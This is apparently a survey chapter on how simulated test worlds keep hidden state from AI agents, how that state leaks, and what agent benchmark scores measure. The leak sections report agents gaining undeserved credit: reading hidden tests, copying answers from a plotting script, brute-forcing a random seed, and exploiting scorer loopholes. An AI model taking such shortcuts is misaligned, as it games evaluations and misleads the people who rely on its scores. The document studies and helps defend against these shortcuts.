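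Even private notes don't prove to the player that the secret stayed the same, because the model can rewrite them at any time. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose keeping the secret outside the model. A program draws the number, stores it in its own variables, as a text adventure does with its hidden state, and scores the guesses. The model only reports the results. Before the first guess, the program also publishes a *hash*, a code that anyone can compute from the number and a long random string but that reveals neither. At the end, the program discloses both, and the player can check that they produce the same code.

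### Models that simulate tools

Some researchers use a language model in place of the program that runs a test world. When an agent calls a tool, such as one that cancels an order, the simulating model writes the result. Researchers can then create a new environment from descriptions of its tools, without building a database or writing the tools' code.

Such a simulator has a larger version of the Hangman problem. If the agent requests a customer's orders, the simulator generates some, and those in its reply become part of the transcript. Anything not in the transcript, such as the stock of each product, remains undecided. Later calls may also make changes that don't appear in any reply. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *state drift* for the silent loss of earlier changes when a simulator has no persistent memory.

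Their own test makes the task easier by supplying the true state. For each of 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments, a model receives the complete stored data and the tool's code, then has to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the data. A program checks both against the results of running the real code. The table shows how often models predicted the new state exactly, as a range across seven models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

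| Changes to the stored data | Test cases | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

How well the models did depended on the kind of change as well as the number of changes. They did better on some of the largest updates because those repeat one simple change, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable.

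One of the cases with five changes involves a tool that checks a one-time password. The tool has to mark the password as used, count the attempt, record that the check succeeded, update the login session and save the time. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right reply, but none got all five changes right. Qwen3.5 missed only the time, which came from the computer's clock when the real code ran, so no model could have worked it out from the data and code. Cases like this make the scores understate how well the models reasoned about the other changes.

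Correct replies are still a concern because the state behind them may be wrong. For four of the models, when a case involved three or more changes and the model got the state wrong, its reply was still exactly right 50% to 64% of the time. An agent that received such a reply would see no sign of the error until it looked up the data later.

All seven models in the table ran without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped a lot in the file-archiving test, so these figures may understate how well a simulator could perform with it.

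### Gecko's written state

In *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent first tries its tool calls on simulated tools, where a mistaken order or deletion does no harm. If a judge model finds that the attempt failed, the agent gets an explanation and tries again from the same starting state. When an attempt succeeds, the agent uses it as a guide for working with the real tools.

Gecko keeps a written summary of the state and gives it to the simulator before each reply. If the summary includes "apples in cart: 3" and the agent removes one apple, a model changes the entry to 2. Zhang and colleagues found that on a set of tasks with several rounds of tool calls, GPT-4o solved 61.0% without rehearsal, 72.0% with the full system, and 68.0% when the written state was removed. The judge's feedback mattered more, since removing that instead cut the result to 61.5%.

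Gecko's summaries have no true state to be compared with, so Zhang and colleagues checked their usefulness indirectly. They had the judge evaluate attempts whose outcomes they already knew. It recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts with results from the real tools and 91.3% with simulated results. It caught 87.5% of the failures in both cases. The simulation therefore misled the judge only occasionally, though this test gives little evidence about details that the judge did not need.

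In tasks with several rounds, the agent uses the real tools at the end of each round, which corrects any errors in the simulated state before the next one. Errors within a round can still build up.

An airline's bookings are a harder case because tool descriptions don't include which seats are free. For the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent read the real database during rehearsal and simulated only the tools that would change it. GPT-5-mini's success rate on the airline tasks then rose from 57.0% to 65.0%, with about three times as many tokens used.

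### Training without a stored state

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUSTEE, a system with no stored state. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, generates tasks for training another agent, plays the customer, writes the tools' results and scores the outcome. When it simulates a tool, its input is the conversation so far, the tools' descriptions and the customer's goal.

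They argue that the tool results used in training must be reasonable and consistent but need not be true. An agent looking up the weather in Seattle, for example, can learn from an invented forecast to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and report what comes back.

To check consistency, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated 100 recorded episodes with tools that are supposed to change stored data. The average ratings out of 5 were 4.72 for internal consistency and 4.82 for the simulated tools. These are surprisingly high compared with the results in *EnvSimBench*, which took its tools from the same collection.

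The two studies measure different things. DeepSeek could judge only what appeared in the conversation, whereas Liu and colleagues' program compared every stored value. A wrong value that no later call retrieves would not lower DeepSeek's rating. TRUSTEE's training episodes also last at most six agent turns, so a forgotten change has little time to matter. Tang, Huang and colleagues expect the simulator to become less reliable with many tools and long conversations.

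The training did help. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained entirely in worlds simulated by the same model improved from 39.9% to 46.4% on tool tasks with several rounds. On τ²-Bench's shop tasks, it rose from 43.0% to 45.6%, a gain well within the margin of error.

### What a stored state costs

Storing a single secret takes very little space. The private notes in Baldelli and colleagues' work usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, while keeping all the earlier reasoning took about ten times as many. However, the more reliable design for the notes requires an extra model call after every reply.

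Training agents takes much more computing time when a whole world is built from code and a database. Tang, Huang and colleagues compared their system with EnvScaler, which uses commercial language models to write executable environments. Three Qwen models each took between 140 and 170 hours to train in those environments, compared with 30 to 43 hours in the simulated ones on the same number of processors. These figures don't include creating the environments.

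The extra expense did not consistently produce better agents. The 4-billion-parameter model did better on four of six sets of test tasks after training with EnvScaler, while Qwen3-8B did better on all six after training with TRUSTEE. Many of the differences were small. An invented and partly undecided world may be good enough for short practice tasks.

A language model is not accurate enough at keeping state for a test like τ-bench, which compares the final database with the correct one. If the model kept that database and missed one of five changes, an agent that had made every call correctly would fail.

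## How hidden state is kept from the model, and how it leaks

A score in these environments is hard to interpret if the agent may have learned the hidden state in an unintended way. For example, an agent that reads a bomb's colours in an error message earns the same points as one that inspected the bomb. A *leak* is any way that hidden state reaches an agent that was supposed to discover it or do without it.

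| Environment | Where the state is | What the tested model receives | What decides the score | Likeliest leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered boxes | in the program that generates the text | the starting contents, every operation and a question | comparison with the recorded contents | wording that gives an object's last location |
| Text adventures | in the running game's memory | the game's reply to each command | points or checkpoints in the game | walkthroughs in the training data |
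| Three-agent bomb search | in the game program | filled-in templates and teammates' messages | points for defused bombs | the error message for a wrong cutter |
| Two-player bomb game | the bomb in the video game, the rules in the manual | screenshots for the Defuser, the manual for the Expert, messages for both | the game's own record of solved modules and strikes | the public manual in the training data |
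| Customer service | in a database and the simulated customer's prompt | tool results and the customer's messages | usually comparison with the correct final database | a customer that volunteers facts |
| Hangman | in the host model's notes or reasoning, or nowhere | the player's guesses, and its own notes if it has any | comparison of its answers in copies of the conversation | the host writes the word in a visible reply |

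In each of the first five environments, a program holds the full record, and the agent learns about the world only through the observation rule, the part of the program that produces the text or images the agent receives. Each agent has its own *context*, meaning everything in its prompt, so one agent's observations reach another only in a message. Parekh and colleagues run each player in the two-player bomb game as a separate process, even when both players are the same model. The agent also can't access the scorer. In customer service, the agent changes the database that the scorer reads, because those changes are its answer, but it can't access the correct version.

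Hangman lacks this protection. The host model both stores the word and writes the replies, and nothing outside the model controls what it reveals.

### Two worlds that differ in one bomb

A designer can test for leaks by making two copies of the bomb search that differ only in the colours of bomb 3, then sending both copies the same scripted actions. Until someone inspects bomb 3, every agent must receive identical text in both copies.

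Suppose bomb 3 is red-green in world A and red-blue in world B. Charlie, who carries a red and a blue cutter, tries the blue one before inspecting the bomb.

| Scripted action | Text in world A | Text in world B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie enters the room | bomb 3 is here | bomb 3 is here | identical |
| Charlie applies the blue cutter | wrong colour, the sequence is red, green | wrong colour, the sequence is red, blue | different, so there is a leak |
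| Charlie inspects bomb 3 | red, green | red, blue | different, as intended |

Shortening the error message to "wrong colour" fixes this by making the second row identical. If the bomb in world B started with blue instead, the cut would succeed there and fail in world A, so the texts would differ even with the short message. That difference is part of the game, because trying a cutter has to have some result. Before running the test, the designer therefore needs to list which actions may reveal each hidden variable and how much each action may reveal.

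A program can run this test without a language model by replaying the same actions in both worlds and comparing the texts. It should compare everything the agent would receive, including error codes and lists of valid actions. The second world should be an edited copy of the first, with the same random events, because generating a new world could also move the bombs. Comparing the two worlds can expose a leak that a reader of one transcript would miss. For instance, the interface might call some bombs "heavy" only when the sequence includes blue.

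The idea behind the test comes from computer security, where it is called *noninterference*. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a computer system with one function for how commands change its state and another for what each user sees. These correspond to the transition and observation rules. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this, one deletes the first group's commands from a sequence and compares the second group's output with and without them. The two outputs must match for every possible sequence.

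The bomb test changes a starting value, but Goguen and Meseguer's version, which deletes actions, also works in the bomb search. Deleting Alpha's red cut on bomb 4 from the invented episode would not have changed any of the text Charlie received before it tried its own red cutter.

Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude from their model information that users get from outside the system and what users can infer from information they are allowed to have. In a simulated world, the first could be a walkthrough in the language model's training data, and the second could be a regular pattern in how the worlds are generated. The paired-world test detects neither. It also covers only the action sequences that the designer tries, so a world can pass it without meeting the original definition.

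Researchers can use the same method to study a model's beliefs. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 negotiations between language models and 2,880 follow-up questions, each of which changed one factor in a fixed transcript. A model's estimate of its partner's preferences shifted when only the model's own stake changed. The evidence about the partner was the same, so the shift was an error in the model's reasoning, not a leak from the environment.

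### One writer or two separate agents

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) studied what happens in simulated conversations when the characters don't have separate contexts. They used Sotopia, a set of 90 social situations in which two characters have private goals. In one, a seller asks $100 for an antique chair and the buyer wants to pay $80.

They ran the situations in three ways. In Script mode, one model read both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In Mindreaders mode, two agents took turns, and each could read the other's goals and secrets. In Agents mode, each agent knew only its own goals and secrets. GPT-4 then rated how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10, in 450 conversations for each model and mode.

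| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Mindreaders | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |

Both models did worst in Agents, where the agents were properly separated. Letting the agents read each other's goals closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between Agents and Script for Mixtral, but only a third for GPT-3.5. The single writer in Script has more information, and it can also simply make the characters agree because it controls both.

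Two of the tasks show these advantages. In one, strangers at a party each have a private list of friends and must find a friend they have in common. That friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in Script mode and 39% of the way through in Agents mode. The single writer could see both lists, so it had a character "guess" the right name early. In a bargaining task, 94% of scripted conversations ended in a sale, compared with 30% of those between separate agents. Separate agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely, which may be the right choice for a buyer with a limited budget.

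Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and tested it in Agents mode. Its average rating rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and its sales rate rose to 93%. They conclude that it copied the scripts' agreeable style rather than learning to negotiate. They write that the training helped with bargaining but hardly at all with finding a friend. The scores in their appendix show the opposite, so it is unclear which task improved.

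Both models date from 2023, and later results are mixed. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a system based on GPT-4o to compare Script mode with separate agents on the Sotopia situations. Before each reply, an agent wrote down what its partner probably believed, wanted, intended and felt, then chose among several possible answers. These agents scored higher than Script mode on some measures of dialogue quality. The extra steps may explain the higher scores, so the result does not show that separation alone no longer does harm.

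In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), strict separation lowered the performance of teams with a builder and several directors, but the gap closed when the team could explore. More information does not always help. In the simulated auctions of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), every agent had a rough ranking of the others' values and costs. Adding exact figures for both sides lowered total gains for the GPT models and Grok but raised them for Gemini, though there were only 15 markets. None of these studies repeats all three of Zhou and colleagues' modes with the strongest models of late 2026.

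Separate contexts also let researchers test whether an agent shares the right facts with the right partner. A model that writes every part never has to decide what to share with whom. On *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test built for this purpose, the best model scored 0.62 out of 1.

Researchers do not always report which arrangement they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, to learn that an early version was close to Script mode. Zhou and colleagues propose a standard card for reporting such details. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, similarly ask researchers to state explicitly what each agent is exposed to and when it acts.

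### Files, seeds and numbering

Even with separate contexts, an agent may be able to reach the hidden state in another way, such as by running code that opens the file where it is stored. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in records of agents' test runs. In one software-repair task, the agent could read both the corrected code and the hidden tests.

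*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. One task was to run three scripts and report the label of the orange line in the final plot. The agent opened the plotting script and copied the label without running anything.

Designers usually fix such leaks by keeping the state and the answers in a process or on a machine that the agent cannot access, and sending the agent only observations. In the bomb search and the text adventures, agents can't open files because the program accepts only game commands. Separation would not fix the CORE-Bench task, because the agent needs the plotting script to do the work. The designers would instead have to ask about something that appears only in the results.

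An agent that finds a simulated world's random seed can reconstruct all of its hidden state. In a case that Shao and colleagues constructed, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and it could see that the program took a seed as a setting. It tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the data from the first round, and then picked the best option in every round. The agent never opened a private file, so a search for suspicious file access would have missed the leak. Designers can prevent this leak by drawing the seed secretly from a range too large to search and by varying or hiding the generator's other settings.

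The fixed seeds in the two-player bomb game are safe as long as the players cannot run the generator. But the missions are public, so solutions to these particular bombs could eventually enter training data.

Numbering can leak information too. In another constructed case, the task was to work out from data which variables influenced which others. The program had numbered the variables so that each influenced only higher-numbered ones. A method that exploited this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. Shuffling the numbers before showing them to the agent removes the clue.

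The bomb search would have the same weakness if its program created the bombs in order of size, because bomb 5 would always be the one with three phases. The paired-world test would not detect this, since editing bomb 5's colours by hand leaves all the visible text unchanged. A designer could instead generate a few thousand worlds and check whether any visible number or name predicts a hidden variable better than chance.

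### Task text and error messages

Sometimes the designers write the answer into the text themselves. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) tested which error messages best help an agent correct a rejected request. The ten tasks involved converting recipes under rules the agent could not know, such as a required brand of gluten-free flour. One kind of message explained the problem in plain English, and another added the exact correction in a form a program could read.

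At first, the plain explanations did about as well as the ones with corrections. The plain explanations turned out to contain the corrections too, including brand names and exact amounts. Removing them widened the gap less than expected, which led to the discovery of a second leak. The test program had been pasting the designers' notes into the prompt, including one that said the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream.

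The two leaks had hidden the effect that the experiment was meant to measure. With both closed, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 60.0% of attempts with plain explanations and 96.7% with exact corrections, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 46.7% and 86.7%. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 50.0% and 63.3%, a difference that could easily be chance with 30 attempts for each kind of message.

The fix is to write error messages that identify the problem without giving the answer, and to keep notes for graders out of the prompt. Canedo and Chethan also wrote a script that collects the correct values from the grading code, adds giveaway phrases such as "11 eggs", and searches for them in all the task text the model will see. If the script finds a match, the test does not run.

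Such a script and the paired-world test catch different mistakes. The paired test detects any difference in wording, so it can catch a paraphrase that nobody thought to list in the script. But if a designer has typed "cut red, then green" into the instructions, editing the bomb's colours doesn't change that sentence, so the paired test passes and only the script finds the leak.

### Facts from a later date

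The answer to a question about turn 5 should not depend on what happened at turn 8. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked whether an employee, Morgan, could have known by 5 March that a customer, Acme, was likely to leave. A report dated 12 March says that Acme was at risk. An agent that reads it may answer "yes" based on the report, which Morgan could not have seen by 5 March.

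GroundEval checks every document the agent opens against the date in the question and the access rights of the person concerned. Its test world is an invented company with 72 people and 22,530 events over 60 days, recorded in nine systems such as email, Slack and Salesforce. GroundEval scores the agent's answer and how it gathered evidence, combines the two scores, and multiplies the result by (1 − v)², where v is the proportion of the agent's tool calls that break the date or access limits. An agent that breaks them in a quarter of its calls keeps 56% of its combined score.

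In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to answer whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. The discussion was recorded only in the meeting transcripts, which her role did not allow her to open. The model inferred that she had access to the transcripts because she had attended another meeting with the same people, and it wrongly answered "yes". The program counted seven violations.

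Flynt also guards against leaks in the questions. A language model phrases them without receiving the answers, and a program rejects any question that contains its answer. In half of the questions about what someone could have known, the correct answer is "yes". In a quarter, the person lacked access, and in the rest, the information came too late. This balance prevents an agent from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. That strategy may have affected results on the questions about teammates' knowledge in the bomb search.

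The experiment was small, with one model and 96 questions, 30 of them about what someone could have known. On those 30, the model's average answer score was 0.214 when it could search the documents and 0.200 when it had none. Searching helped so little that the test provides little evidence of how often a more capable agent would break the limits.

A stricter fix makes the search tool return only the records that the person could have opened on that date. The agent then cannot use later facts by accident, but the test no longer measures whether it would respect the limits on its own.

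### How often leaks affect scores

Shao and colleagues examined records of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They count a leak as misleading only if the test made the information or shortcut available and the agent received undeserved credit. A run does not count if the agent opens a hidden file but does not use it. They measure inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. They could do this in only five cases, where scores range from 0 to 1.

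| Case | Inflation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An empty submission received full marks | 1.00 | check that the submission is valid before scoring it |
| A loophole in a scoring program | 0.859 | reset the scorer between runs and test it with deliberate cheats |
| Repeated feedback revealed the target | 0.835 | limit feedback that reveals the score |
| Variable numbers revealed the direction of influence | 0.621 | shuffle the numbers |
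| The agent could find the paper that contained the answer | 0.447 | remove details that identify the paper |

These figures show how large the effect of a leak can be, but five selected cases can't establish its typical size. Two of the cases come from the makers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, who had reported their own scores with and without the shortcut.

The proportion of misleading runs ranged from zero on five sets of runs to 67.0% on Frontier Science, a set of research questions. It was 66.7% on AutoLab and at most 21.7% on all the others. The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 successful attempts out of 960, so the misleading runs were 34% of all attempts. That benchmark accounts for 331 of the 431 misleading runs in the audit. For five other benchmarks, the researchers had picked out suspicious runs in advance, so those percentages do not estimate how common leaks are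 on each benchmark as a whole.

The language model GPT-5.5 identified the misleading runs. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, it flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source (76% recall). It also wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine solutions, so 94% of its flags were correct (its precision).

The precision is this high partly because most runs in the sample had copied. If only 5% of runs had leaks and the detector raised two false alarms for every 12 clean runs, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. But its false-alarm rate must be much lower on some benchmarks, since it flagged none of the 820 runs in the five sets with no misleading runs.

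Most of the audited benchmarks involve coding or research, and they include none of the six environments in the table at the start of this section. Coding agents can search files, run programs and often use the web, so they have many more ways to find an answer than an agent that can only move between rooms. The percentages therefore do not apply to text adventures or bomb games, although leaks through numbering, feedback and scoring could occur in those too.

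Mohl and colleagues included a customer-service test, τ²-Bench, when they used language models to search transcripts for flaws. One of their scanners looks for runs in which the agent had access to the answer. They compared its results with human judgements of 333 transcripts from several benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, the scanner caught an estimated 70% of the problems and correctly cleared 84% of the other transcripts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 42% and 95%. They describe specific problems in some benchmarks, but not in τ²-Bench. They do mention an earlier audit that found a data leak in an agent for the original τ-bench. The agent's prompt contained worked examples.

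They also calculated how many transcripts a reviewer needs to read. Suppose 5% of runs contain a leak and a human reviewer notices 80% of leaks. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of revealing a leak, so the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. If 75 transcripts look clean, the true rate is probably below 5%. With a scanner that catches only half of the leaks, the same check takes about 120 transcripts. Scanners make it practical to read that many, but people still have to check the flags.

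Transcripts are least helpful when the leak comes from training data. In a security test called CVE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a program and used the program's secret key without first looking for it. The key was public, and the model had apparently memorized it. Both scanners flagged this, but neither they nor the human grader could confidently classify it as a leak or a fair use of public knowledge.

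## What the scores measure

Closing the leaks makes a success easier to trust, but a failure can still have several causes. Suppose the team in the bomb search runs out of rounds with one bomb left. The score would be the same whether Charlie forgot where the bomb was, planned a poor route to it, never received the message to go there, wrote commands that the game couldn't interpret, or needed only two more rounds.

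To separate these causes, researchers can remove one difficulty, keep everything else the same, and see how much the score rises.

### Removing one difficulty at a time

| Change to the test | Cause it isolates | Which of the six cases tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the agent the whole world state | having to find hidden facts | bomb search, but only with a separate planning program |
| Keep the agent's records for it | losing track of known facts | Hangman, by keeping the model's earlier reasoning; bomb search in part, with notes that the model wrote itself |
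| Give the agent the solution | planning | text adventures, with hint booklets; customer service |
| Remove the partner | communication | two-player bomb game; customer service |
| Make actions easier to enter | a clumsy interface | text adventures, with lists of valid commands; two-player bomb game, with labels on the screen |
| Stop the clock or allow more steps | lack of time | two-player bomb game; text adventures |

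The table leaves out the numbered-boxes test because it has no partner, clock or actions. The test's control is the set of boxes that no operation touches. A model that answers correctly about those boxes can read the text and write an answer in the right form, so its errors on the other boxes probably come from failing to track state.

Showing an agent the full state gives it information that perfect records of what it has seen and read would lack. In the invented bomb-search episode, Charlie's records would not have included Alpha's unannounced cut, so only the full state would have corrected Charlie's mistake. A team that does well with the full state but badly with perfect records is failing to find or share information rather than forgetting it.

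None of the six cases tested the same language model both with and without the full state. Li and colleagues compared their agents with a planner that had access to the full state, but the planner also used a search algorithm and controlled all three agents. Its lead over the GPT-4 team therefore combines the effects of hidden information, planning and coordination.

In customer service, Barres and colleagues ran two comparisons. In one, they removed the customer. In the other, they kept the customer and gave the agent the full list of steps that would solve the problem, including the steps on the customer's phone. The agent no longer had to diagnose anything, only to guide the customer through the list. With the list, success rose for both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and more for o4-mini, so failures came from planning as well as communication.

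Barres and colleagues also wrote a version of the company's policy that spelled out the workflow for each problem. This version helped slightly when the agent had no list of steps. When the agent had one, both models did worse with the new policy, perhaps because having two sets of instructions was confusing.

The scores don't fully separate other causes of success or failure. Hint booklets reveal facts about a text adventure's world as well as the steps to take. A single player in the bomb game can't misunderstand a partner, but it has to do both jobs and has no messages to look back at. Hangman scores don't distinguish forgetting the secret word from giving it away.

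### Hanabi with and without bookkeeping

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares different amounts of bookkeeping in the card game Hanabi. Two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players together build a pile in each colour, in ascending order, and score a point for every card they add, up to 25.

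On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight clue tokens. A clue identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team loses one of its three lives for a wrong play, and the game ends if it loses them all.

Clues also carry indirect information. Suppose a player holds a yellow 5 and a red 1, and a teammate gives the clue "red". The player learns that the second card is red and can infer that the first is not. The three prompts in the study differ in who has to make and remember such inferences.

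- **Bare card details ("Watson").** The prompt gives the current state of the game, the other players' cards, and what clues have directly established about each card. It would state that the second card is red, but not that the first isn't.
- **Deductions from a program ("Sherlock").** The prompt also lists every colour and number that each card could still have, given the clues. It adds advice on strategy and tells the model to work out probabilities step by step.
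- **The model's own record ("Mycroft").** The program's list is gone. The model writes down what it thinks each player knows about their cards, receives this record on its next turn, and has to update it. The prompt also includes its previous move and its reasons for it.

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models with the first two prompts and four of the best with the third. In most experiments, every player on a team was a copy of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size, generally with the same ten shuffles of the deck. The table shows two models' scores, averaged across team sizes. The whole numbers are calculated from the score differences that Ramesh and colleagues report.

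| Model | Bare card details | Deductions from a program | The model's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | about 14 | about 17 | 14.9 |
| o4-mini | about 14 | about 15 | 11.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9 points from the second prompt and lost about 3.7 when it had to keep its own record. o3 lost only about 1.2, so it relied least of the four models on the program's deductions.

Models without extended reasoning scored below 10 with the bare prompt, and all but one scored even lower with the second prompt, which was meant to make the game easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points and Grok-3 lost 3.9. Such models could follow simple rules such as "always play the safe move", but instructions to calculate probabilities often confused them.

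The second prompt changes several things at once, so its benefit may not come from the deductions. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by having Grok-3-mini play one five-player shuffle ten times with each prompt. The model averaged 14.5 points with a prompt from an earlier benchmark that included the deductions, and 15.4 when they were removed. It averaged 16.1 with the full second prompt, which included the deductions and told the model to calculate with them. The model apparently made little use of the deductions until the prompt told it how. But these differences are small and come from a single shuffle. One game that ended with 3 points lowered the bare prompt's average from 13.2 to 12.2.

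o4-mini scored lower when it kept a record than when it had bare card details. Errors in the record could explain this, but the third prompt also left out what clues had told the other players, which the bare prompt included, so some of the drop may come from missing information.

Ramesh and colleagues checked the records in five games by having o4-mini, one of the models tested, compare them with the game program's deductions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the deductions was 0.57 for Grok-3-mini and 0.33 for o4-mini, which ranks the two models in the same order as their scores. If the records had used a fixed format, a program could have made the comparison exactly.

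Perfect records would not prevent every mistake. On the first turn of one game, the small model Qwen3-4B was given the program's deductions and shown that its teammate held two playable cards, a yellow 1 and a white 1. Its reasoning treated a clue about them as redundant because the teammate supposedly already knew its own cards, but the game's central rule is that players cannot see their own cards.

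Ramesh and colleagues also tested Hanabi teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini, each model keeping its own record. At every team size, the mixed team scored between the all-o4-mini and all-Grok-3-mini teams. In five-player games, the single Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points. By contrast, programs trained specifically for Hanabi often do much worse with unfamiliar partners. In the bomb game and in ALEM, the survival world, mixed teams scored slightly below the average of the corresponding single-model teams. This is consistent with the Hanabi result, because a score can lie between two others and still be below their average.

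The best language models averaged 15 to 18 points, about the lower quartile of 80,699 games that human players recorded on the website BoardGameGeek. Specialised programs playing with copies of themselves score more than 23. The language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Decrypto, a word game with little to track

Hanabi players have to track cards while reasoning about their teammates. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* uses a word game to focus on that reasoning. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code such as 2-3-4 and gives a public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, then guess the code separately.

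Eve doesn't know the keywords, but past codes and hints are public. If the past hints for the number 3 were "lightning" and "Zeus", for example, Eve may connect 3 with storms. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns. They lose if Bob guesses wrongly twice or Eve guesses correctly twice, so Alice needs to give hints that Bob will understand but Eve won't.

The game has no map, moving objects, tools or arithmetic, and players can always look up the earlier hints, so poor state tracking is unlikely to explain failures. Even so, simple programs that chose hints by how similar words are in meaning cooperated better than the language models. These programs had an unusual advantage because Alice and Bob could use the same data on word similarity. When Alice and Bob used different data and Alice could choose from a wide range of hints, most games ended in misunderstandings.

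The researchers also recorded ten games by human pairs, who won four of them. They then replaced the human Bob with various models while keeping the human hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17% of its replays, and no other model won more than 7%.

Two further experiments tested what models understand about other players. In one, a model playing the eavesdropper Eve guessed the keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers revealed the keywords and asked what Eve had believed before, or what a second eavesdropper would have believed. Most models usually gave an answer other than the true keywords, as they should, but they matched Eve's original guess at most 10% of the time. The model couldn't look up that guess and had to produce the same four words again, so the low match rate is stronger evidence of inconsistency than of a failure to understand false beliefs.

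In the other experiment, Alice had to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly on about 52% of turns, but every model except the older Llama 3.1 70B predicted success on nearly every turn, even the first, when Eve had no earlier hints and could only pick one of 24 codes at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference.

Llama was nevertheless the least accurate at predicting Eve's exact guess. The accuracy measure favours the other models' mistake, because an Alice that always predicts the true code is right whenever Eve guesses it, which happens on about half the turns. The finding that newer reasoning models are worse depends mainly on how often they expected Eve to succeed. The newest models in the 2025 experiments were from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's generation. The 2026 conference version of the Decrypto paper compares the models' gaps in reasoning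 about others with those of children under five.

### Ten failures and three trials

Many of these results come from only a few games. In the two-player bomb game, each model failed all ten real-time missions. If a model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of failing n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, a one-sided 95% bound:

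p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures don't show that a model can't do the task. They are slightly stronger evidence that it does worse than people. Human pairs completed 28% of the missions on average, and a player with that success rate would fail all ten less than 4% of the time.

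The bound holds for a model's average success rate across the ten missions, even though they differ in difficulty. This is because, for a given average, ten failures are less likely when the chance of success varies between missions than when it is the same for all of them. The bound applies to other missions only if these ten are representative of them. Parekh and colleagues report that Qwen also failed 50 extra attempts at the easiest mission, which puts its success rate on that mission below about 6% but is little evidence about the other models.

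With the clock stopped, Sonnet completed one mission in ten, up from none. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to 39%, so this difference alone is no evidence that stopping the clock helped. The 110 single-module bombs provide much better evidence. To measure pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time, researchers would have to repeat each mission.

In the bomb search, three trials of each kind of team were enough to show a large difference. The averages and spreads for GPT-4 imply that every trial with notes took fewer rounds than every trial without. There are 20 ways to divide six trials into two groups of three, and only one puts the three fastest in the group with notes, so if the notes had no effect, this would happen by chance 5% of the time.

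Three trials are too few to establish a small difference, such as the gap between GPT-4 and the trained team, or to show that a team is reliable. GPT-4 defused every bomb in all three trials, but a team that does so only 37% of the time would still succeed in three out of three trials about 5% of the time.

The human results for Decrypto are similarly uncertain. Four wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate between about 12% and 74% (a two-sided 95% interval). The models replayed the same ten games three times, which measures variation in their own play but doesn't add new games. Hanabi's repeated shuffles are more useful, because a lucky deck helps every model that plays it.

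### Toy worlds and deployed agents

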